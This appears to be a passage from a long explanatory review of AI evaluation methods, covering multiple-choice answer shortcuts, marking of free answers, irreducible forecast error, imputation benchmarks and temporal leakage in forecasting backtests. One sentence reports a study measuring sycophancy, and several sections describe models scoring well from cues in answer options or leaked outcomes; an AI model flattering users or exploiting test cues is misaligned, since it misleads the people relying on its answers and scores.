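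Before the correction for guessing, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with answer options than without. After the correction, nearly every model still did better with options, and reasoning models generally gained more from them than other models did.

But a small E doesn't prove that a model ignores the options. With four options, E can't exceed 0.75 × (1 − A_FT), because accuracy can't be higher than 100%. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right without options, so its E could be at most 17 points, while a model that scored lower without options could have a larger E.

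Some of the gain comes from the options alone. Most models scored above chance when they saw the options but not the question, and every reasoning model scored higher than every ordinary one. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, all but one of the reasoning models got more than 80% right without seeing the question.

The option "none of the above" was meant to make it harder to choose correctly without reasoning through the problem. With four options, it replaced the correct answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest. When the question was hidden, the average lead of reasoning models over ordinary ones fell from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time, and in their written reasoning they often treated the questions as a trick.

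The change also lowered scores when models could see the question and had already reasoned about it. Reasoning models typically lost 2 to 15 points compared with the ordinary multiple-choice version. When the right answer was missing, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters recognised this only 58% of the time. Otherwise, it nearly always chose a wrong option. Some of those problems were probably too hard for it anyway, but it could still have picked the right answer from an ordinary list.

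### Choosing instead of calculating

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with more recent models. They used 670 graduate-level calculation problems from an existing atmospheric-science benchmark. In one version, the model picked one of four options by letter. In the other, it saw no options and had to write a short program to calculate the answer, and the researchers then ran the program.

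A calculated answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the answer in the key. To make sure that small rounding errors weren't causing the difference, the researchers also tried a very generous tolerance of 20%. They also applied the standard correction for guessing to the multiple-choice scores. The table gives the results for the three models that they ran in both versions themselves:

| Model | With options | Calculated, within 20% | Gap after correction | Gap without faulty keys |
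|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 61.9% | 30.8 points | 15.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 53.0% | 20.5 points | 12.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 points | 26.7 points |

Ran and colleagues summarise the effect as 12 to 39 points, but these aren't quite the same points as in Raman and colleagues' formula. Ran and colleagues compare the corrected multiple-choice score directly with the calculated score, and that difference equals E × k/(k − 1). With four options, it is a third larger than E, so their range corresponds to roughly 9 to 29 points of E, which is still a large effect.

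The last column matters because the original benchmark's answer key had many errors. The 670 problems came from 67 templates with different numbers filled in, and the researchers found faults in 19 of the templates. Removing the problems made from those templates raised the calculated scores by 6 to 18 points but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6.

If a problem's answer key is wrong, a model that calculates correctly will usually be marked wrong. But when the options are visible, a model can still pick the answer in the key, even though no correct calculation leads to it.

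The models' responses show how a model can choose the correct option despite a wrong calculation. When a model's calculation was far off, it often wrote the same wrong number in its multiple-choice response, then chose the nearest option. In the clearest cases, the model wrote that its result wasn't on the list and chose an option anyway. On a problem with several parts, a model could also earn full credit by choosing a single letter, even when its program got one part wrong.

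Choosing the nearest option probably isn't the main explanation everywhere. Raman and colleagues looked at problems that reasoning models got right with answer options and wrong without them. The correct option was closest to the model's earlier wrong answer in only about 23% of these cases.

Another possible explanation is that writing a program is harder than choosing a letter. Ran and colleagues checked this on a separate set of 436 problems without answer options, comparing models' scores when they wrote programs with their scores when they wrote out the calculations in prose. For models that can program competently, the scores differed by about three points, far less than the gaps in the table.

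Current models can be good at calculation despite these results. On the separate set, which has carefully checked answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro calculated 96% of the answers correctly without being given options. But its 94.5% score on the multiple-choice problems wasn't good evidence of this ability, because DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 88.1% on the same problems even though it calculated fewer than half of them correctly.

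### Using the options can be reasoning

A model's gains from seeing the answer options can reflect real understanding, because checking each option against the question can require it. For example, a model that multiplies 9,944 by 1.5, 2, 3.3 and 5 has to apply the concept of a growth factor. Doctors also use elimination as an accepted method of choosing between diagnoses.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined this objection by giving 12 models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. On ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, GPT-5 got 56% right.

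The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations on ARC. In some, the models relied on shallow cues, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts about the options, rejected statements that were false regardless of the question, noticed what several options had in common, or tried to work out the missing question.

Language models were surprisingly good at reconstructing a missing question from its answer choices. When a model tried this and then chose the correct answer, its guess matched the meaning of the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Balepur and colleagues argue that reconstructing the question is itself a skill, and that answering correctly without seeing the question doesn't always indicate a flaw in the model or the benchmark.

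This evidence calls for caution because a written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its choice, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training. The researchers found that the explanations passed several standard checks, but treat them as "soft evidence" and say they can't rule out leaked questions.

The argument also doesn't support every conclusion that people draw from a score. If a benchmark is supposed to show that a model can read a heart trace, a model that works out the answer from the four options alone has shown only that it can reason about the test. Similarly, a model may be able to recognise the result of a calculation but not produce it. That ability is useful for checking someone else's work, but it doesn't help a user who needs the number and has no options to choose from.

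A high score without the question also doesn't prove that a model uses the same shortcut when it can see the question. On the two easier benchmarks, scores rose a lot when models could see the question. On the third, SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, three models answering without step-by-step reasoning scored about the same with and without the question, so their ordinary scores may have come mostly from the options. When they reasoned first, the gap between the two scores widened noticeably.

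### Free answers are harder to mark

Removing the options introduces marking errors, which can make a model look worse than it is and so exaggerate how much the options help.

The program that Raman and colleagues used to mark free answers compares numbers and simplifies formulas. It rounds the correct answer to the precision of the model's answer and then requires an exact match. It can therefore mark an otherwise correct solution wrong because of a small rounding error, or because it can't read the form of the answer. Given answer options, the same model would probably still choose correctly, so some of the measured gain may come from this difference in marking.

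Descriptions are even harder to mark than numbers. *BEDTime* tested models on choosing the correct description of a time series from four options and on writing their own. GPT-4o chose correctly 97% of the time when given plots of one set of artificial series. Only 14% of the descriptions it wrote matched the reference by the strictest measure, which requires the two descriptions to imply each other.

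Neither number is a good measure of what GPT-4o could see in the plots. The choice was easy because the researchers used the most dissimilar descriptions they could find as wrong options. The marking was harsh on written descriptions because a good one can omit a detail in the reference or add a true detail that the reference lacks. If the model's description only has to imply the reference, the match rises from 14% to 48%. Human judges gave GPT-4o 0.89 out of 1 for describing the patterns.

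Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, graded each free answer by a vote of three language models. On a sample of 200 responses, the vote agreed with the majority of human markers 95% of the time. A 5% error rate is too small to explain a gap of 20 or 30 points, but it could easily explain one of two or three.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and free-answer versions of the same questions, mostly from tests of bias and other safety problems. With options, models scored 9 points higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 20 points lower on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The marking method can also decide what a study finds, since marking refusals by keywords instead of with a language model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of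 five findings.

A multiple-choice score can also fail to reflect a model's ability. When Divo and colleagues trained a model on both the questions and the movement data, it got 34% of the three-option questions right, about the same as guessing. On free-answer questions, the same kind of model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for the human participants. Without the movement data, the free-answer score was only 0.21, so the model must have been getting information from the data.

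### Why harder wrong options weren't enough

Benchmark designers often respond to these problems by adding more wrong options and making them more convincing. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten options per question instead of four and leaves out questions that most models answered correctly.

Raman and colleagues tested models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro with the questions hidden, and corrected the scores for the different numbers of options so they could be compared. Most models did worse on MMLU-Pro, but ordinary models still beat random guessing by using the options alone. Two Mistral models gained more from the options in MMLU-Pro than from those in MMLU. Reasoning models gained more from the MMLU-Pro options, which were meant to be harder, than ordinary models did from the MMLU options.

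Adding options lowers the score a model can get by blind guessing, but wrong options that resemble the right answer can still point towards it. Suppose a question asks how much admissions rose and offers four plausible figures: 23,357, 23,257, 13,357 and 43,245. The second and third each differ from 23,357 by a single digit, which suggests that somebody started from 23,357 and changed it.

More convincing options also don't stop a model from testing each one against the question. Testing ten options takes longer than testing four, but the difference matters little for a model that can write thousands of words before answering. As models get better at reasoning, they also get better at using any clues in the options.

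The origin of the wrong options seems to matter more than their number. Raman and colleagues found that models shown only the options beat guessing by the most on benchmarks that people had originally written as multiple choice. Where the options had been added later to free-answer problems, often using real mistakes by other models, some models did worse than guessing. GAMETime uses the correct answers to other questions as wrong options, so once names are removed, the options have no pattern that gives away the answer.

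### Better ways to test

The easiest remedy is to run an input-removal test before publishing a benchmark. Evaluators should use the strongest model available, since weaker ones miss shortcuts, and report results for each type of question separately. It also helps to swap in the wrong data, as Tan and colleagues did. If a model does equally well with a series from another game, it isn't using the series.

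Evaluators can then repair the questions that fail. Balepur and colleagues describe a question about which object best demonstrates a reaction that releases heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only object that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the shortcut no longer worked.

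An input-removal test can't detect a model that uses the options together with the question. For this case, Raman and colleagues recommend having the model write out a solution before it sees the options, then name a letter immediately once they appear. They found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options as long as the model did all its reasoning before seeing the options.

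The method works less well for models that always reason before they answer, because they can reason again once they see the options. Raman and colleagues avoided this problem with the Qwen3 models by switching off reasoning for the second step, but many other models don't allow that. For those, replacing the right answer with "none of the above" in some questions at least limits how much the options can help.

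Evaluators can also stop models from comparing options by showing only one at a time. They measure the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question and count the most probable one as its answer. But this method creates a new problem of interpretation, because it can greatly raise or lower scores. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that, averaged over 22 models, accuracy fell from 78% to 42% on a set of difficult science questions and rose from 34% to 71% on a test of choosing the most natural ending for a story.

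For numerical problems, the best remedy is probably to hide the options, have the model calculate the answer, and compare the result with a carefully checked key, as Ran and colleagues did. This removes every clue in the options, and a program can still mark the answers. The evaluator has to choose how much error to accept, but raising the tolerance from 5% to 20% changed the scores in their study by only 2 to 3 points.

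Hiding the answer options works only when the question has a determined answer, such as the difference between two known counts. An evaluator can also hide the options when asking for a forecast of next month's admissions, but a wrong forecast doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

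## Why can a forecast be wrong when the reasoning behind it was sound?

A single miss doesn't show whether a forecaster reasoned badly or was unlucky. But the average squared error over all possible outcomes is exactly the sum of a part that no forecaster can avoid and a part that a better forecast would remove.

Suppose the hospitals in a region will admit 1,000 influenza patients next week, or 2,500 if there is an outbreak. Given everything known today, the chance of an outbreak is 10%. Forecaster A predicts 1,150, the probability-weighted mean of the two outcomes (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 2,500). Forecaster B ignores outbreaks and predicts 1,000.

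In 90% of cases there is no outbreak, so B is exactly right and A is off by 150. Someone who saw only one week's result would probably prefer B, even though only A used all the available information.

### Splitting squared error

Let Y be the outcome, I the information available to the forecaster, and f the forecast. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is m = E[Y | I], the mean of Y given I, which is 1,150 here. The surprise, e = Y − m, is the part of the outcome that the forecaster can't predict from I. It is −150 without an outbreak and +1,350 with one, and it averages zero: 0.9 × (−150) + 0.1 × 1,350 = 0.

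The forecaster's miss combines the distance from the best forecast with the surprise:

f − Y = (f − m) − e

Squaring both sides gives

(f − Y)² = (f − m)² − 2(f − m)e + e²

The next step is to average over everything that could happen given I. The distance f − m doesn't depend on the outcome, and the surprise averages zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of e² is the variance of Y given I. This leaves

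expected squared error = Var(Y | I) + (f − m)²

Var(Y | I) is the irreducible error. In the example it is 0.9 × 150² + 0.1 × 1,350² = 202,500. Forecaster A predicts m, so A's expected squared error is 202,500. Forecaster B's prediction is 150 away from m, which adds 150² = 22,500 and brings B's expected squared error to 225,000.

Only the (f − m)² term can reflect reasoning, and it makes up a tenth of B's expected squared error. The other nine tenths would remain if B corrected the mistake. When an outbreak occurs, A's squared error is 1,822,500, nine times its expected value, even though A made no mistake. It would take many weeks of forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart by their results.

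Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* and show where it depends on I. If a forecaster has information from outside I, such as a leaked copy of next week's count, then f − m can rise and fall with the surprise. The middle term then no longer disappears, and the error can drop below the supposed minimum.

The split between irreducible and avoidable error also affects comparisons between subjects. A model may have a much larger error on influenza than on electricity demand because influenza is less predictable. Wan and colleagues prove that if series differ far more in irreducible error than in the model's avoidable error, ranking them by squared error comes close to ranking them by noise. Such a ranking is very weak evidence of which subject the model reasons about best.

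A forecast that never changes may still be the best one. If the chance of an outbreak is 10% every week, the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 1,150 admissions every week, although admissions never equal 1,150. Similarly, when Wan and colleagues had general-purpose forecasting models predict the hourly returns of 1,000 US shares, the forecasts were almost flat lines near zero. When the same models predicted the shares' trading volume, which is much more predictable, the flatness largely disappeared.

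Some of the error was avoidable, however, despite the low predictability. The models were also poor at predicting which shares would do better than others, and a training method that put some weight on this ranking nearly tripled the correlation between predicted and actual returns across shares. This avoidable error was hard to see in the squared error because the noise was so large.

### Irreducible error depends on the information

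"Irreducible" means irreducible for someone with only the information I. Suppose a laboratory report warns of a new influenza strain in one week out of five. An outbreak follows half of these warnings and never occurs without one. The overall chance of an outbreak is still 10%.

Someone who reads the report should predict 1,750 after a warning and 1,000 otherwise. For this reader, the irreducible error averages 112,500 instead of 202,500. Forecaster A, who still predicts 1,150 every week, now has an avoidable error of 90,000 on average. A reasoned badly if A had the report and ignored it, but may have reasoned perfectly if A never received it. The error is the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to know what information each forecaster had.

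With real data, nobody knows the best forecast m, so nobody can calculate the split. In *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*, Lin, Zuo and colleagues (2026) generated artificial series from known equations, so they could calculate both the best forecast and the irreducible error. They ran 24 forecasting methods on pairs of series that differed in a single respect and measured which part of the error changed.

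Two initial checks tested whether the procedure worked. Making the series noisier, with nothing else changed, increased the expected error, and the procedure attributed 99.8% of that increase to irreducible error. Deleting the most recent value from a method's input also increased the expected error, and the procedure attributed all of that increase to the distance between the method's forecast and the best forecast.

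In one of the main tests, the series switched more often between states. For 14 of the 24 methods, squared error went up even though the forecasts moved closer to the best forecast. An evaluator who saw only the error scores would have concluded that these methods had got worse.

In another test, Lin and colleagues strengthened the links between several related series. Expected error rose for all six models, but only 0.7% to 3.9% of the rise came from forecasts moving further from the best possible one. The rest was irreducible error, which even the best possible forecast would have. The size of this effect is specific to the artificial systems used, in which stronger links spread random shocks more widely.

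Being closer to the best forecast doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning either. When a series switches quickly between states, the best forecast for the distant future approaches the long-run average, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the methods' forecasts may simply have been approaching the same average. Their best forecast also uses some simulation details that the methods couldn't see. The measured distance therefore reflects missing information as well as mistakes, as with A's 90,000 when A has no laboratory report.

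### The best number depends on the measure

If the evaluator uses absolute error instead of squared error, B beats A on average. B's expected absolute error is 0.1 × 1,500 = 150, and A's is 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 1,350 = 270.

The mean minimises expected squared error, while the median minimises expected absolute error. The median here is 1,000, because there is a 90% chance of exactly 1,000 admissions. B reached this number by forgetting about outbreaks, but a forecaster who had considered them carefully and knew that the measure was absolute error would also have said 1,000. You can't tell from the number alone whether a forecaster considered outbreaks.

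Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed how misleading comparisons of forecasters can be. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a very volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knew how the data were generated and predicted each day's true mean. The "optimist" always predicted 5, and the "pessimist" always predicted 0.05.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
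|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist, who looked at no data, had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician because the distribution was very skewed. It had many small values and a few huge ones, so its median was less than half its mean. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who gave the median instead had an absolute error of 0.86, the lowest of any forecaster.

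Gneiting concludes that evaluators should either announce the measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) repeats this advice for forecasts of conflict. It applies equally to language models, because if the prompt is only "predict next week's admissions", there is no way to tell whether 1,000 or 1,150 is the better answer.

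### Why a distribution reveals more than one number

The simplest way to find out whether a forecaster has considered outbreaks is to ask for the whole distribution, meaning the probability of each possible outcome. A would put 90% on 1,000 and 10% on 2,500, while B would put 100% on 1,000.

A distribution can also reveal a misunderstanding that can't be seen from the mean. A third forecaster might predict 1,150 because they believe admissions will fall between 1,100 and 1,200. Their single number is the same as A's, but their distribution shows that they have the wrong idea of what could happen.

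The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives credit for the extra information. For a single number, it equals the absolute error.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | 202,500 | 270 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 225,000 | 150 | 150 |
| 90% on 1,000 and 10% on 2,500 | 202,500 (using its mean) | 150 (using its median) | 135 |

The full distribution has the best CRPS, and the best single number for either of the other measures can be calculated from it. A forecaster who reports it no longer has to guess which measure the evaluator will use.

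Scores for distributions also have a part that no forecaster can reduce. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) derives this part for log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Expected log loss is the sum of the outcome's entropy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is, and it is the same for every forecaster. The divergence measures how far the forecaster's probabilities are from the true ones.

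In the outbreak example, a forecaster who correctly gives an outbreak a 10% chance has an expected log loss of 0.325, which equals the entropy. One who gives it 1% has an expected loss of 0.470. A forecaster who gives it 0% has an infinite loss if an outbreak occurs. A single outbreak would prove that forecast wrong, but it wouldn't prove that 10% was right.

### The influenza forecasts behind the example

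FluSight, the challenge that Liu and colleagues cite for their influenza example, already collects forecasts as distributions. In each of the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons, 26 teams submitted weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions for the United States as a whole, the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico, one to four weeks ahead. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, which are the values that admissions should stay below with probabilities from 1% to 99%. The ensemble forecast was the median of the teams' values at each quantile.

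Mathis and colleagues scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score and compared them with a simple baseline. The baseline's central forecast for each of the next four weeks is last week's count, and its ranges come from the size of earlier week-to-week changes. In the first row of the table, the models include the ensemble and the baseline.

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that beat the baseline | 6 of 23 | 12 of 18 |
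| Ensemble's score relative to the baseline (lower is better) | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Ensemble's rank | 2nd | 5th |
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% ranges, one week ahead | 89% | 86% |
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% ranges, four weeks ahead | 83% | 78% |
| Worst week, one week ahead | 75% | 29% |
| Worst week, four weeks ahead | 62% | 15% |

In the first season, most models were less accurate than a baseline that assumed next week would be like last week. Unforeseeable events can't easily explain this, since they affected the baseline too. A model with access to past admissions could have matched the baseline by repeating last week's figure, so at least some of its extra error was probably avoidable.

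The forecasts were worst when the epidemic changed quickly. In the autumn of 2022, national admissions rose from about 1,000 a week to a peak of 26,600 in early December, then fell to 3,000 by the end of January. The ensemble's 95% ranges for one week ahead were least reliable in late November, when they contained only 29% of the outcomes. Mathis and colleagues note that most ensembles predict too few admissions during a steep rise and too many during a steep fall.

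Even a perfect forecaster would show some of this pattern, so it doesn't by itself show a reasoning error. Forecaster A is 1,350 too low in every outbreak week, although no better forecast was available. Forecasts will be too low in weeks picked out afterwards as surges, because a surge is partly a surprise by definition. It's fairer to group weeks by what was known when the forecasts were made, for example by taking every week that followed three weeks of growth. If the forecasts in that group are too low on average, the forecasters had a bias they could have corrected.

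The 29% is also weaker evidence against the forecasts than it looks. A single national surge can push most states outside their ranges in the same week, so forecasts for 52 places are not 52 independent tests.

Whole-season results are better evidence of avoidable error, because they include the calm weeks. Nearly all the models were overconfident, with 95% ranges that contained the outcome less than 95% of the time. Mathis and colleagues suggest that the lack of comparable past data may have contributed, since hospitals had only recently begun reporting influenza admissions in this way.

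Later seasons support this explanation. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) found that the ensemble's 95% ranges for states and territories contained 81% of outcomes in 2022–23, 92% in 2023–24 and 91% in 2024–25. The 81% doesn't even include most of the steep rise in autumn 2022, because the comparison began in late November.

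Easier seasons don't fully explain the improvement. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, the 2024–25 season had two separate peaks and reached more than 50,000 admissions a week, compared with fewer than 30,000 in each of the previous two seasons. The baseline's score for states and territories that season was 66% worse than the ensemble's. So at least some of the earlier overconfidence was probably avoidable.

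The choice of measure affects the scores of real forecasts too. In 2022–23, the Johns Hopkins model CovidSP scored 88% worse than the baseline on ordinary admission counts. When Mathis and colleagues used the logarithms of those counts, so that errors were measured roughly as a proportion of admissions, the same forecasts scored 18% better than the baseline. The top five models were the same either way, although their order changed slightly in 2022–23.

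### Filling gaps

Imputation has less irreducible error than forecasting because the data after the gap are also available. A random walk, in which each step up or down is random and independent of the others, illustrates the size of the difference.

Let each step have variance s, and let L be the last known value. The value five steps after L equals L plus five unknown steps, so the best forecast of it has an expected squared error of 5s. Now suppose that R, the value ten steps after L, is also known. The value five steps after L then equals both L plus the first five steps and R minus the last five.

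The best estimate of the midpoint is the average of L and R. Its error is half the difference between two independent sums of five steps. Each sum has variance 5s, so their difference has variance 10s and the error has variance 10s/4 = 2.5s. Knowing R halves the irreducible error variance at the midpoint, from 5s to 2.5s, but doesn't remove it.

Elsewhere in the gap, the benefit depends on how close the missing value is to R. For a value j steps after L, the irreducible error is j(10 − j)/10 times s:

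| Steps after the last known value | Forecasting | Imputation, with the value at step 10 also known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | 0.9s |
| 5 | 5s | 2.5s |
| 9 | 9s | 0.9s |

The same thing happens with outbreaks. Suppose next week's count is missing from the record, but the count for the week after is available. If four outbreaks in five last long enough to raise that later count, and nothing else raises it, someone filling the gap will recognise most outbreaks. The irreducible error then drops from 202,500 to about 44,000.

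The length of the gap determines how much the later data help. In a random walk, a single missing value between two known neighbours has an irreducible error of 0.5s, a fifth of the error at the middle of a ten-step gap. Higher errors on longer gaps don't by themselves show that a model is worse at reasoning about them.

*TSI-Bench* (2024), the imputation benchmark that Liu and colleagues cite, compared 28 methods on eight datasets covering air quality, traffic, electricity and intensive care. Du, Wang and colleagues hid 10%, 50% or 90% of the values, either as single points or in longer stretches, and scored each method's answers against the hidden values by mean absolute error, mean squared error and mean relative error. Errors were generally higher for longer stretches, as we would expect from the random walk.

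When 10% of the points were hidden individually, drawing a straight line between the neighbouring points gave the lowest absolute error on three of the eight datasets. On the electricity data, even repeating the last known value beat all 24 neural networks.

More recent tests work similarly. *Zeus* (2026), which introduces a general-purpose time-series model, hides between 12.5% and 50% of the steps in 192-step sequences, either at random or in blocks that average eight steps. It reports both squared and absolute error for the same filled-in numbers, although different numbers minimize the two expected errors when the distribution is skewed.

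### Values that are missing for a reason

Testers can score a filled-in value only if they know the true one, so they hide some of the recorded values. *Modeling Information Blackouts in Missing Not-At-Random Time Series Data* (2026), for example, uses traffic speeds from 147 road detectors in Seattle. About 5% of the readings are already missing, but the tests hide further readings and score only the values filled in for those.

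This works well if real values go missing by chance, but it can fail badly if they go missing because of what they would have been. Suppose the hospitals in the outbreak example are too busy to report during half of all outbreak weeks but report in all the remaining weeks. If 10 out of 100 weeks are outbreak weeks, the record contains 90 normal weeks and 5 outbreak weeks, and the 5 missing weeks are all outbreak weeks.

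If a tester hides some of the recorded weeks at random, the answer that minimizes squared error is about 1,079, because only 5 of the 95 recorded weeks were outbreaks. A model that learns to give this answer will get the best possible score on the test, but it will be 1,421 too low in every real gap, where the true number is 2,500. Someone who knew why hospitals stop reporting could have given the right answer for every real gap, but would have scored worse on the test by applying that knowledge to the hidden weeks.

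*Missing Pattern Recognized Diffusion Imputation Model for Missing Not At Random* (2026) argues more generally that gaps created by testers follow a different distribution from natural ones, so artificially hidden data alone can't reveal the distribution of the values that are really missing. The three gap patterns in the benchmark by Du and colleagues don't solve this problem, because they describe the shape of a gap and not its cause.

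Testers can hide values in more realistic ways. *Multivariate Time Series Data Imputation via Distributionally Robust Regularization* (2026) makes extreme values more likely to disappear, as happens when a sensor reaches its limit. *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine* (2026) cites studies of health data in which realistic gaps changed which methods performed best. In one, Toye and colleagues deleted values from real clinical signals to imitate actual causes of missing data, and filling the gaps with a straight line between the known values beat all eleven methods they tested. These tests are more informative than hiding values at random but still depend on the testers' assumptions about why data go missing, which nobody can fully check without the values that were never recorded.

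## Why can a forecast be right when there was no reasoning behind it?

A model can forecast correctly without reasoning if it already has access to the outcome, if the series continues its pattern, or if most questions in the test have the same answer. With access to CDC's later report, a model could have forecast exactly 33,301 influenza admissions for the week ending 27 December and beaten every real forecaster.

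Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model through its training, its search tool or the question itself. It mainly affects backtests, in which evaluators ask about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. Backtests are popular because they give results immediately, while real forecasts can take months or years to score.

### Leakage through training and through the question

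Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date after which nothing should appear in a model's training data. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that these dates are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a meeting.

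A question's inclusion in a backtest can also reveal its answer. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 runs a backtest with a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 the evaluator could only know the answer if it was "no". Paleka and colleagues found that similar logic can be used to answer at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another.

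Questions written from old news reports can also give away their answers. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even simple classifiers got over 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions right.

The safest check is to use only questions that resolve after the model's release. ForecastBench, a running test of people and AI systems, uses only questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that this rules out training on the answers. However, researchers have to wait for the outcomes, and new models have few resolved questions to be tested on. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) notes that such short test periods have little statistical power. Hiding names and dates in older questions is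 quicker but leaves subtler cues, and training a new model on old text alone is expensive. *WorldReasoner* (2026) found that using older questions unchanged can make models with recent cutoffs look much better than they are.

### Leakage through search

Many forecasting systems search the web, and evaluators often rely on the search engine's date filter to keep out pages from after the cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 resolved questions. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

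One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's filter let through a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023.

The researchers then gave pages to a language model and asked it for forecasts on 93 questions. With pages free of later information, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as without any pages (0.244) and barely better than always saying 50% (0.25). With pages that contained strong leaks, the score was 0.108. The effect of leaks on an average question would be smaller, because the researchers chose only questions with at least one page that revealed the answer.

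Removing every page with later information wouldn't fully solve the problem, because search engines also use later information to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute appeared prominently, although the institute became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A better solution is to save the search results before anyone knows the outcome. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, did this for 150 questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on events and the price serves as a probability. Every two days, they recorded what four search services returned. Once the outcomes were known, they repeated some of the searches with date filters for 60 of the questions and had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from the results:

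| Search results | Questions whose results revealed the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, filtered by date afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, filtered by date afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered by date afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |

Most of the 10% in the first row comes from outcomes that were already public when the researchers saved the results, or from mistakes by the language model that looked for leaks, rather than from real leakage.

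Saved results let evaluators compare models on identical evidence, but someone has to collect them in advance, and a different search needs a new collection. Careful filtering takes less work and can remove most leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that only 1.37% of 10,000 search results still stated a later fact after filtering. Even so, if leaks were spread independently, a model that read 50 results would have about an even chance of seeing at least one, though not every later fact gives away the answer.

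### How much does leakage inflate a score?

A common test for leakage in training compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this test doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Relative to human forecasts, four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions than on the later ones.

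A model's training data is more current just after its cutoff than a year later, so its forecasts can legitimately score better near the cutoff. Leaked outcomes also raise scores near the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate these two effects, however many questions there are.

They also model what leakage does to a single forecast. Let h be the probability the model would give honestly, Y the outcome (1 or 0), and w the weight the forecast puts on leaked information. The forecast is then

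P = (1 − w)h + wY

and leakage lowers the Brier score by

(h − Y)² × w(2 − w)

Suppose a forecast made without leakage gives an event a 30% chance, and the event happens. The Brier score is 0.49. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the outcome (w = 0.5), the forecast becomes 65% and the score falls by three quarters, to 0.1225. The formula also implies that leakage distorts scores most on surprising outcomes, where the forecast without leakage would have been far off.

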